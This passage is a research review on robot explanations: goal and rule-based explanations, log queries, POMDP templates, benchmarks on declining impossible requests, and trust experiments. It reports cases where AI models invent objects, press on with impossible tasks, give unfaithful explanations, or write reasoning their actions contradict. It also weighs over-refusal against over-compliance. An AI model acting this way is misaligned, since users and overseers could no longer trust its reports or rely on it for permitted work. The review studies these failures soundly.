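SLURP and LTLMoP, the systems that explained conflicting instructions, can also report the robot's goal while it works. LTLMoP labels each controller state with the goal the robot pursues in it. When the user asks, "What are you doing?", SLURP traces the current state's goal back through the generation tree to words. The reply can be more specific than the original command. In an example from Lignos and colleagues, the user says only "Follow me", but SLURP turns this into a separate goal for each room, so the robot can name the room it is heading for.

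The method is less helpful when the goal is obvious and the route is not. In the earlier detour example, the robot goes to the kitchen through the study because the user has banned it from the dining room. It replies, "I'm currently trying to 'visit kitchen'." It would have given the same reply if there had been no ban and it had taken the direct route, so the reply can't explain the detour. The reply leaves out the ban because the ban is a safety rule, and the labels on the controller's states refer only to goals.

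Lignos and colleagues' game for impossible tasks already includes a one-step check that finds the instruction forbidding a move. The same check could help answer a question such as "Why didn't you go through the dining room?" by testing that move and returning the instruction that forbids it. This would work only if entering the dining room were the robot's next possible move. If the room were two rooms away, the first step towards it would be allowed, and the program would have to compare whole routes.

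*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a program that makes this kind of comparison. Its rules are written in an extended form of temporal logic, and each has a priority. The robot will never break a rule to satisfy any number of lower-priority rules. In the demonstration, a simulated robot is in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. It should leave with as many items as possible but, more importantly, it must not leave with anything it hasn't paid for. It can afford only one of the two items, so it buys the glasses and leaves.

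The program handles a "why" question as follows:

1. If the question assumes something false, the robot points this out. For example, someone might ask why it didn't buy anything.
2. If the robot could not have done what the person had in mind, such as buy both items, it says so. The program cannot yet explain what made this impossible.
3. Otherwise, the program finds the best way of doing what the person had in mind, judged by the robot's own rules, and compares it with what the robot did.

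Suppose the person asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, which it could have done by buying the watch and stealing the glasses. The robot first answers only that doing so would have broken more important rules. If the person asks for more detail, it describes the theft and names the rule the theft would have broken. The person can also ask what the robot would have done under different rules. For example, without the instruction to take as many items as possible, it would simply have left.

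For the detour, this procedure would find that any route through the dining room breaks the ban, which is the answer the user wanted. The procedure can also show that the robot had no reason for a choice. Buying the watch would have satisfied the rules just as well as buying the glasses, so a faithful answer has to say that the choice was arbitrary. The program's main weakness is that it assumes the robot's actions always have their expected effects and that the robot knows everything relevant about its surroundings, two conditions that rarely hold for a physical robot.

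### The log

People also ask about things that happened hours or days ago. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, used a robot's log files as its memory. Their CoBots deliver objects and escort visitors around an office building, and have travelled more than 1,000 kilometres without a driver. Sixty times a second, each robot records messages on more than 50 topics, including its position, battery voltage, current task and whether its path is blocked. Developers normally use such files only to find bugs.

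The program turns a question into a search with an operation and some filters. For "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?", it selects the book deliveries and returns the greatest distance. It looks up words such as "farthest" in a store of meanings it has learned. If a word is missing, it asks the user and remembers the answer. Perera and Veloso tested it on 133 questions from 20 people, starting with an empty store. By the end, it could interpret about five questions in seven without asking for help or making a mistake.

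They also wanted users to be able to check the answers. When someone asks about its shortest task, the robot gives the duration, 42 seconds, along with the date, the offices where it started and finished, an office it passed on the way, and the time at each. In another of their examples, the robot reports 14 escorting tasks that took 2,163 seconds in total, with an average of 145.50 seconds. The average should be 154.50. Two digits were swapped, probably in typing, and a reader can spot the error only because the answer also gives the number of tasks and the total time.

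Perera and Veloso's questions concern time and distance, not reasons. A log might show that a robot detected a person just before it turned left, but it would also show thousands of other messages from the same second. To explain the turn, the robot would need a record of how its software used those messages. *The “why did you do that?” button* (2020) uses such a record, a trace of the events in the program's execution, to answer users' questions. It adapts a method for debugging programs that reason about beliefs and goals.

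### The decision model

Wang and colleagues generate explanations from the robot's decision-making model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is used to choose actions when the true state of the world is uncertain. In their simulation, a scout robot and a human teammate search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building and declares it safe or dangerous, and the teammate then decides whether to wear protective gear. The gear takes 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off, but if the teammate enters a dangerous building without it, the teammate dies and the team must restart the mission.

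A POMDP has six parts:

- **States (S)** are the possible facts about the world, including hidden ones, such as whether there are gunmen in the café.
- **Actions (A)** are the robot's choices, such as which building to visit and whether to declare it safe.
- **Transition probabilities (P)** give the chance that an action will lead to a particular result. For example, calling a building safe when it contains toxic chemicals will probably harm the teammate.
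- **Observations (Ω)** are the readings the robot can receive from its sensors.
- **Observation probabilities (O)** give the chance of each reading in each state, and so allow for sensors that miss things.
- **Rewards (R)** score each state. The robot gains by getting buildings searched and keeping its teammate healthy, and loses as time passes.

The robot stores its belief about the hidden facts as a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every reading. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that there are gunmen in the café. Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and never reports any who aren't there. If the camera detects nobody, the chance that there are gunmen in the café is:

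(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23

The robot then compares the expected reward of each declaration. If we count only lost time and assume that the teammate follows the robot's advice, wearing the gear adds 60 seconds. Early in the mission, when starting again would set the team back four minutes, going in without gear loses an average of 0.23 × 240 ≈ 55 seconds, so the robot declares the café safe. Later, when starting again would set the team back ten minutes, the average is 0.23 × 600 = 138 seconds, so it declares the café dangerous. The robot is 77% sure both times that there are no gunmen, but its advice changes because a mistake would lose more time later in the mission.

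Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for all six parts of the model. Each template leaves something out:

| Part of the model | Example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | The recommendation | Every reason for it |
| Belief about the state | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | How sure the robot is | Which sensor caused the doubt |
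| Outcome | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" without gear. | What the teammate is risking | The evidence for the risk |
| Observation | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | What the robot sensed | How reliable the sensors are |
| Sensor accuracy | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | A known weakness | What the camera detected this time |
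| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | What the robot is weighing against safety | How much weight it gives to each |

In the café example, a teammate who heard only how confident the robot was would be confused when it called the building dangerous. The reward template would help most, though the teammate couldn't tell from "a little" how the robot weighs a minute's delay against a death.

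All these sentences are faithful to the model, but the model may be wrong. If the robot overestimates its camera's accuracy, it will also overstate its confidence. Reporting observations is more useful in that case. Wang and colleagues gave some robots a faulty camera and had some of them report separately on the camera, the microphone and the chemical sensor. A teammate who meets gunmen after hearing that the camera detected none knows which sensor to doubt. A single confidence figure combines all three sensors, so the teammate cannot tell from it which one was wrong.

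The templates also don't identify which reading determined the robot's conclusion. A builder could find out by changing one reading at a time and recalculating. If the robot would still have called the café dangerous without the chemical reading, that reading was not decisive.

### Learned policies and adjustable detail

A robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) may have no written goals or rules to consult. It may have only a policy, which is a table or neural network that gives an action for each situation. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents algorithms that describe such a policy in words and answer general and specific questions about it. Hayes and Shah applied the algorithms to hand-written conditional rules as well as to learned tables and neural networks. A description of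 a whole policy could help a co-worker notice that a robot's general behaviour is wrong, but it is less likely to explain a single surprising action, which may be an exception that the summary leaves out.

Answers can also vary in detail. People cannot tell from looking at a robot which route it took, so Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, had mobile robots narrate their journeys. Veloso (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, lists three settings for these narrations. Abstraction determines whether the robot talks about coordinates or about rooms and corridors, locality determines which part of the route it covers, and specificity determines how much it says about that part. A detailed narration in *Why did the Robot do That?* begins "I started from room 3201, I went through the 3200 corridor" and goes on to mention a lift, a bridge and a kitchen. This would suit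 someone who wants to retrace the route, but a person who asks why the robot is late needs only the cause of the delay, which the narration may not include.

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) uses a large language model to turn a robot's sensor data into a narrative and finds that this helps people recover from the robot's failures more efficiently.

### Faithful answers and simplified ones

Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot that works among people must give faithful explanations, not ones that merely fit its behaviour. They illustrate the difference with a flagpole and its shadow. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a program might learn to predict a robot's actions from its sensor readings without identifying what causes those actions.

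Arnold and colleagues also give practical reasons. A robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip, or it may have wrongly believed that someone told it to let go. These faults need different repairs, and only a record of what the robot was trying to do can distinguish them. They are especially critical of robots that appeal to social rules they do not follow. They consider it manipulative for a robot to say "I'm just trying to help" after hurting someone if nothing in its software represents helping.

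For *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), an expert watched videos of underwater vehicle missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing. The researchers built a decision tree from these comments. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, the program compares the tree with the state of the mission. It might reply, with medium confidence, that the vehicle is getting a satellite position fix or moving to a safe depth. Later in the mission, it may give just one of these reasons with high confidence.

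This method works with any controller, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also expect the explanations to suit operators, because the expert is one of them. But the reasons come from the expert's understanding of the vehicle, not from its software. If a software fault sent the vehicle upwards, the program could still report that the vehicle was getting a position fix. The explanations are most likely to mislead when the vehicle malfunctions, which is when the operator most needs the truth. A builder with no better method could at least word the answer as a general statement, such as "Vehicles usually do this to get a position fix."

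There is a good case for simplifying a robot's explanations, and Arnold and colleagues accept much of it. People in a hospital corridor can't wait for a full audit of a robot's decision, and a delivery robot may only need to say which floor it is going to. Arnold and colleagues describe their own robot's first answers as "accurate, but imprecise", with more detail available to anyone who asks. LeMasurier (2024) reports that users preferred explanations that gave a short answer first and details on request. A NASA design for autonomous boats, described in *Tech Briefs*, keeps all the sensor information that led to a behaviour so an operator can ask for it.

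A robot's explanation can therefore be both brief and faithful if the robot chooses carefully what to leave out. Suppose it takes a detour around the dining room and says, "I'm trying to visit the kitchen." That is true, but someone watching might conclude that the dining room door was locked. "I was told to stay out of the dining room" is just as brief, and it explains why the robot didn't take the route the person expected.

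### Which questions to support

To find out what people want to ask robots, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework (*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, 2025). The participants gave 1,893 usable questions, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. The table lists the five most common categories and the one participants rated most important, with a likely source for each answer.

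| Category | Share | Example | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | The log |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" | A list of skills, or a planner |
| How well it went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | The log and a standard to compare it with |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | Goals, rules or the decision model |
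| State of the home | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | The world model |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | A simulation, or a description of the policy |

Fewer than one in ten questions were "why" questions. Participants rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. Questions about possible problems averaged 4.01 out of 5, and "why" questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score. People with little experience of robots asked for simple facts more often. Questions about task details made up 23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for more experienced people.

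These figures are a good reason to build a searchable log first, at least for a household robot. They are weaker evidence that "why" questions matter less after an unexpected action, because the participants had little to be puzzled by. Most of the videos came from public demonstrations in which robots did their chores successfully, and only a few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. Wachowiak and colleagues want to add videos of robots making errors or breaking social rules. Even so, 28% of the "why" questions named an alternative, such as asking the owner before throwing away the milk. To answer these, a robot would need to compare what it did with what the person expected, as the program in the shop does.

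A language model can now produce a fluent answer to any of these questions, even if the robot has not recorded the facts. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's logs and decision process may make up the answer.

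## Getting robots run by learned models to recognise and explain impossible requests

The systems described so far mostly detect impossible tasks using hand-written rules, actions or scripts. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. A VLA learns from recordings of robots doing tasks, so nobody has to specify what each movement requires. But a program cannot search a VLA for a minimal core or prove that a task is beyond it. The robot has to recognise an impossible request from the camera images and the instruction, and it may be wrong.

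Recorded demonstrations are little help in teaching a robot to recognise and explain impossible requests. For example, a hundred demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate don't show what to do when there is no bowl.

Explanations are also harder, because the model that gives the explanation may not be the one that controls the robot's movements. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google DeepMind model that talks to people and plans the steps of a task, then hands the movement to a separate VLA. If someone asks why the arm swung left, the planning model can give a fluent answer, but because the VLA produced the movement, that answer may be no better than a bystander's guess. The arrangement does help with refusals, because the planning model can decline a request without sending the VLA an instruction.

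### Eight kinds of request to decline

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models used as robot planners abstain when they should, either by refusing a request or by asking for clarification. They distinguish eight kinds of request that call for abstention. The last column of the table gives the share of requests that six models combined declined.

| Kind of request | Example | Number in the test | Declined |
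|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" when there are several blocks | 420 | 2.6% |
| Missing details | "Move that over there" when nobody is pointing | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Personal taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Physical impossibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
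| Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" when the robot has only a camera and a gripper | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" when it is already off | 957 | 11.6% |

To build the test, Yeke and colleagues took 1,250 photographs from five collections of robot data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each photograph, with their sizes, states and positions, and suggested objects that would be out of place there. A program with fixed rules then searched these lists for problems, such as an object too big for a container or a monitor that was already off, and inserted the results into sentence templates to produce 6,069 requests. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that a supposedly impossible request might have been possible if the original list was wrong.

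Each model received a photograph and a request, and described what it would do as the robot. GPT-5.4 Mini then classified the reply as acting or abstaining. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed with human judges 97.5% of the time. The models declined these shares of the requests:

| Model | All requests | Missing object | Ambiguous object | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 36.3% |
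| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 5.4% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the only one of the six models built for robots, declined less than half as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of requests with reasoning turned off, but only 9.8% with it set to high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may lead a model to construct a workaround instead of recognising that it should stop.

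The largest group of GPT-5.4's failures, with 964 cases, consisted of picking one of several possible objects without asking. This is often harmless. Someone who asks for a red bowl may be happy with either of two, so the 2.6% for ambiguous objects is less alarming than it looks. The 430 cases in which the model invented an object are more serious. In another 188, it proposed to squeeze or lift something to learn a property it had no sensor to measure.

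The instructions to the models probably explain part of the low scores. Yeke and colleagues told each model to respond with what it would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", and did not mention declining. They then tried other instructions on 1,000 of the requests. Adding a policy under which abstaining was acceptable raised the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 90.8%, and adding examples as well raised it to 93.6%. With both the policy and examples, the rate for GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 15.4% to 88.6%.

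The test contains only requests that a robot should decline, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The results therefore do not show whether the new instructions made the models better at recognising impossible requests or just more likely to refuse.

### Refusing or just failing

A VLA that outputs only movements cannot refuse in words. If it doesn't complete an impossible task, it may have not attempted it, or it may have tried and failed. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) separates these cases by pairing each impossible instruction with a possible one that starts from the same arrangement of objects in a simulator. If the robot completes the possible task, its failure on the impossible one is not simply a lack of skill, and the researchers can compare its movements in the two runs.

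Eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) attempted each of 1,413 impossible instructions from five starting arrangements. The instructions contain contradictory demands, name an absent object, describe a position wrongly or ask for something physically impossible.

The table's second column of figures shows how often the robot completed the original, possible task even though the instruction no longer made sense. The last column covers only pairs in which the robot completed the possible task but not the impossible one. It shows how much closer the robot's hand still got to the original object, as a percentage of its normal approach. For example, if the hand normally gets 30 centimetres closer to a bowl and now gets 21 centimetres closer, the figure is 70%.

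| Model | Completed the possible task | Completed it despite an impossible instruction | Approach to the object in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% |

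When given an impossible instruction, OpenVLA pursues the task and fails along the way, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence". Its completion rate fell by 56.2 percentage points, but in the failed runs the robot's hand still made more than two thirds of its usual approach. Someone counting only completed tasks could mistake these failures for refusals and conclude that OpenVLA was the most cautious model.

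They also measured how much the robots reduced their movements in failed runs. A robot that stood still would score 100%, but the averages ranged from 13.3% to 37.0%. A third measure, the similarity of the first 20 movements, is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same place. Even a motionless robot would score fairly well if the normal run had covered only a few centimetres by then. Individual runs varied widely, and Hou and colleagues do not claim that every failure was a case of persistence.

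Self-contradictory instructions had the least effect. π0.5 completed the original task 93.8% of the time with these instructions, compared with 95.0% with the matching possible ones. SLURP and LTLMoP can detect many such conflicts from the user's sentences alone, but a VLA that has learned to associate a scene with a familiar task may hardly use the sentence.

Hou and colleagues also tried a prompt telling the robot to check the instruction and hold back if something was wrong. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often after impossible instructions, but its success on possible tasks fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points, so the prompt disrupted both models generally. The other six models showed smaller or opposite changes.

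### Searching before reporting that something is missing

A robot sometimes cannot tell from where it stands whether a request is possible. Yeke and colleagues judged each reply against a single photograph, but a plate missing from the photograph may be on the other side of the kitchen. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether simulated agents search properly before reporting that an object is absent.

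Each instruction names an object and indicates the room it should be in. The agent has to reach that room in a scanned building, look around, and report whether the object is there. In the main test, 718 instructions were possible. In another 718, a language model had replaced the object with another plausible object, and an image-recognition program had checked that the new object was not in the room. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%.

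Su and colleagues wanted a score that an agent could not raise by giving up at once. An agent gets zero for a run if it never reaches the room or reports the wrong answer. Otherwise, its score is:

C × min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p)

C is the share of the room's objects that came into view, p is the distance the agent travelled while searching, and ℓ is the length of a reasonable search. Suppose a reasonable search is 10 metres long. An agent that travels 5 metres, sees 60% of the objects and correctly reports that there is no plate scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it travels 20 metres and sees everything, it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

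DUET, a network trained on example routes, reached the room in 53.8% of runs, and reached it and gave the right answer in 33.8%. For ROAM, which Su and colleagues designed for this task, the figures were 58.6% and 37.6%. Once in the room, both systems answered correctly less than two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. Their average scores were only 4.2 and 6.1 out of 100.

One reason was giving up too soon. NavGPT, which navigates with a language model, searched for an average distance of 2.7, compared with 9.9 for ROAM. ROAM uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it, and it estimates how much open floor lies in each direction so that it can head for unsearched areas. Su and colleagues argue that agents trained to imitate searches are also prone to giving up early, because the examples contain no clear signal that a search is finished.

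The language models in ROAM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones would probably search better. But when ROAM wrongly reported that an object was missing, the most common cause was failure to reach the right room (55.7%), followed by problems recognising objects (31.0%). These errors affect how a robot should word its report. "There is no plate in the kitchen" is false if the robot has been searching the lounge. "I searched the room next to the stairs and didn't see a plate" is more faithful, and it gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

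### How cautious a robot should be

A robot can make the mistake of attempting an impossible task or refusing a possible one. Making it more cautious usually reduces the first mistake but increases the second. The right balance depends partly on how common impossible requests are.

Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven tries. Suppose a household robot receives 700 requests to fetch things, and 100 are impossible because the object isn't where the person remembers it. If a new prompt raised the share of impossible requests the robot declined from 18% to 91%, roughly as in Yeke and colleagues' test, the robot would make 73 fewer pointless attempts. But if the prompt also made the robot refuse 12% of the 600 possible requests, 72 useful errands would go undone, almost cancelling the benefit.

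This calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. A pointless trip to the kitchen wastes a minute, while forcing a keyboard into a cup could break both. Asking "Which block?" takes only a few seconds, so the robot should check with the user first whenever a mistake would be serious, as with changing a task.

To find the right setting, a builder has to measure both mistakes on the same robot. Hou and colleagues did this, but for VLAs, which may tolerate long prompts less well than planning models. Google DeepMind has since introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planning models. According to The Robot Report, it tests whether a model can predict if a task is possible and ask for human help when unsure. Hansen and Xu leave the details to a technical report. The safety gains they highlight for Gemini Robotics ER 2 are in obeying physical constraints and noticing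 people nearby, which are different skills from recognising an impossible request.

### Separating the facts from the wording

Once a robot has decided to decline a request, a language model can word the reason clearly. But Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that an explanation the model makes up can still be convincing.

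Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, reduce this risk by giving the language model less to decide. The content comes from an ontology, a structured store of facts and relations such as "plan X is cheaper than plan Y", and the language model only rephrases it. They tried this with a robot arm and a person who together inspected trays of metal cases for computer drives. The system explained how one inspection differed from another:

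1. A program analysed recordings of 18 inspections. For each, it worked out the number of tasks, the time taken and the "cost", meaning how often the robot was unsure and left a case for the person to check.
2. Logical rules compared the inspections and labelled each as typical or atypical. A value counted as typical if it fell within the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the inspections, and an inspection was typical only if all three of its values were.
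3. Another program retrieved the facts about two inspections and joined them into a text.
4. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrote the text. Its instructions were to make it shorter and easier to read without changing the meaning.

The third step produces accurate but awkward text. One example begins "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". The language model rewrote this as "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", then gave the figures. Across all 153 pairs of inspections, it shortened the most detailed texts from an average of 1,789 words, which take about twelve minutes to read aloud, to 132 words, which take less than one minute.

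To check that the meaning had survived, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two texts, ignoring common words such as "the". Texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. The averages for the three levels of detail were 0.71, 0.87 and 0.79. They take this as evidence that the explanations kept their meaning, but the measure cannot show this because it ignores word order. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score 1 even though they contradict each other. A better test would extract every number and comparison from the new text and check it against the ontology, which holds the right answers.

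Reading the results also revealed one bad failure, a 941-word explanation full of bullet points that was harder to read than the original. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recommend that anyone using the method check its output. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

Other systems that they review let a language model write more freely from the robot's logs, sometimes with camera images added. This takes less preparation and can answer questions that nobody planned for, whereas the ontology in the inspection study covers only three properties of each run. But the model also has to identify the cause from the log, and it may get it wrong. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared their explanations only with the awkward texts from the third step, so their study does not show how much accuracy the ontology adds. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues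 (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found that researchers choose widely different measures. This also makes it difficult to compare results across studies.

The same division of labour could work for impossible requests. The program that Yeke and colleagues used to build their test already records that the keyboard is larger than the cup and marks the pair as infeasible. A robot could pass that record to a language model, which would only phrase the reason. If the robot had misjudged the size of the cup, a technician could find the error in the record.

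### Whether written reasoning matches the movement

Some models write out their reasoning before they act. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini Robotics 1.5 sorts laundry by colour. Its reasoning starts with the rule that white clothes go in the white bin and other colours in the black one, then covers picking up a red sweater, and then how to move the sweater closer. According to Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the newer planning model "can explain its thinking and actions", though this is a manufacturer's description and not a test result.

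A robot's model may not choose a movement the way its preceding text suggests. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" for the mismatch between a robot's written plan and what its movements bring about. Reasoning can also improve a robot's performance without faithfully reflecting how it chose its action, and in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two properties.

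One study examined models that drive cars. Each model described the scene, justified a manoeuvre, named it and then produced a path. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran five checks on whether the description matched the camera image and whether the later steps agreed with one another. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. The basic model passed all five checks on only 27.7% of about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Its justification matched the manoeuvre it named in 95.1% of cases, but matched the path it produced in only 43.2%. The text was mostly consistent, so someone who read it without watching the car would have had little reason to doubt it.

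Further training to make the paths more accurate raised the overall figure to 43.4%. Foutter and colleagues then trained a version with an added reward for consistency. It reached 61.4%, but its paths were about 4% less accurate. The consistency reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also did the final scoring, so some of the improvement may reflect what Gemini tends to score highly.

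The models did much worse with unexpected dangers. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The version trained for consistency got both the written response and the path right in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

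Even perfect consistency would not prove that the reasoning was faithful, because a model could generate a path first and then write text to match it. A direct test would be to change the text and see whether the movement changes accordingly. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way but consider such tests generally impractical as a training target. For refusals, a simpler safeguard is a separate program that blocks the robot's movement whenever the robot concludes in its written reasoning that the request is impossible.

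## Testing whether explanations calibrate trust

A robot's explanation can be faithful and clear and still leave people following its advice when they shouldn't. To test for this, researchers have to watch people work with a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, because advice that is always right doesn't test people's judgement. Wang and colleagues did this with the simulated scout robot whose decision model appeared earlier. They measured several things that people often lump together as "trust". Their published averages also make it possible to estimate how often people followed the robot when it was wrong, a figure they did not report.

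A false alarm from the robot makes its teammate waste a minute on protective gear, and a missed danger can kill the teammate and restart the mission. A test needs consequences like these, because experimenters learn little about trust from people who obey a robot when little is at stake. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which people went along with an incompetent robot when the consequences were trivial.

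### Six robots and five measures

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person completed three missions of eight buildings each with the same robot, and so received 24 recommendations. The robot came in six versions, which combined two levels of ability with three kinds of message.

The reliable robot was always right. The faulty robot had a camera that could not detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, but it never declared a safe one dangerous. People found out whether the advice was right when they entered the building, so they could learn from experience.

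Every robot announced its conclusion, for example "I think the place is safe." Some said nothing more, others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment," and the rest also reported what their chemical sensor, camera and microphone had each detected.

For the faulty robot, both additions contained a clue to its mistakes. The camera would miss a group of gunmen, but the microphone could still pick up their conversation. A teammate who heard all the readings could notice the conflict, and in the confidence version the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest people could learn rules of thumb, such as not following the robot when its confidence was below 75%, or wearing the gear whenever the microphone picked up unfriendly conversation.

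The comparisons depend on having all these versions. If every robot were reliable, more obedience would always look like an improvement, and if all were faulty, researchers would have no deserved level of trust to compare the ratings with. Researchers also need the robots that gave no explanation to tell whether people judged well because of the explanations or because they had learned from their own mistakes.

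Wang and colleagues then measured five things:

- **Stated trust** is a person's average answer, from 1 to 7, to questions about the robot's ability, which they answered after each mission.
- **Felt understanding** is their average agreement, on the same scale, with statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process".
- **Compliance** is the share of their decisions that matched the robot's recommendation.
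- **Correct decisions** are the share in which they wore the gear in a dangerous building or went without it in a safe one.
- **Mission success** is the share of missions that the team completed.

This definition of a correct decision comes from a companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). The main paper is vaguer and gives "ending in safety" as its example. The difference matters because someone who wears gear in a safe building ends in safety but wastes a minute. The results fit the stricter definition. Under it, following a robot that is always right is always correct, so the two averages should be identical for the reliable robot, and they are.

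### Why compliance misleads

Compliance is a convenient measure of trust because a computer can count it without asking people questions, but high compliance is good only if the robot's advice is good. The faulty robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, or about 4 times in 24. The table shows three imaginary people who receive its advice.

| Person | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Compliance | Correct decisions |
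|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every time | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 83% |
| Judges perfectly | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 83% | 100% |
| Doubts at the wrong moments | 16 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 83% | 67% |

The person with perfect judgement has a lower compliance score than the one who never thinks about the advice. Comparing compliance with the robot's accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The second and third people both appear ideally calibrated, because they follow 83% of the advice from a robot that is right 83% of the time, but the third has followed all of the wrong advice and rejected four good recommendations.

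Scores for compliance and correct decisions also stay close together when the robot rarely errs. They can differ by at most the robot's error rate, because following correct advice adds equally to both. If the robot is wrong 2% of the time, a person who always follows its advice and one who rejects only its wrong advice would differ by two percentage points on either score. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.957 between compliance and correct decisions, which they attributed to the rarity of the robot's errors. They suggest that future experiments vary how often the robot is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

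### What happened with the faulty robot

Wang and colleagues left out 20 people with incomplete records and analysed the other 140. The averages were:

| Measure | Faulty, no explanation | Faulty, sensor readings | Faulty, confidence | Reliable, no explanation | Reliable, sensor readings | Reliable, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 | 6.39 | 6.57 | 6.18 |
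| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.71 | 5.51 | 5.82 | 6.27 | 5.53 |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 81.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |
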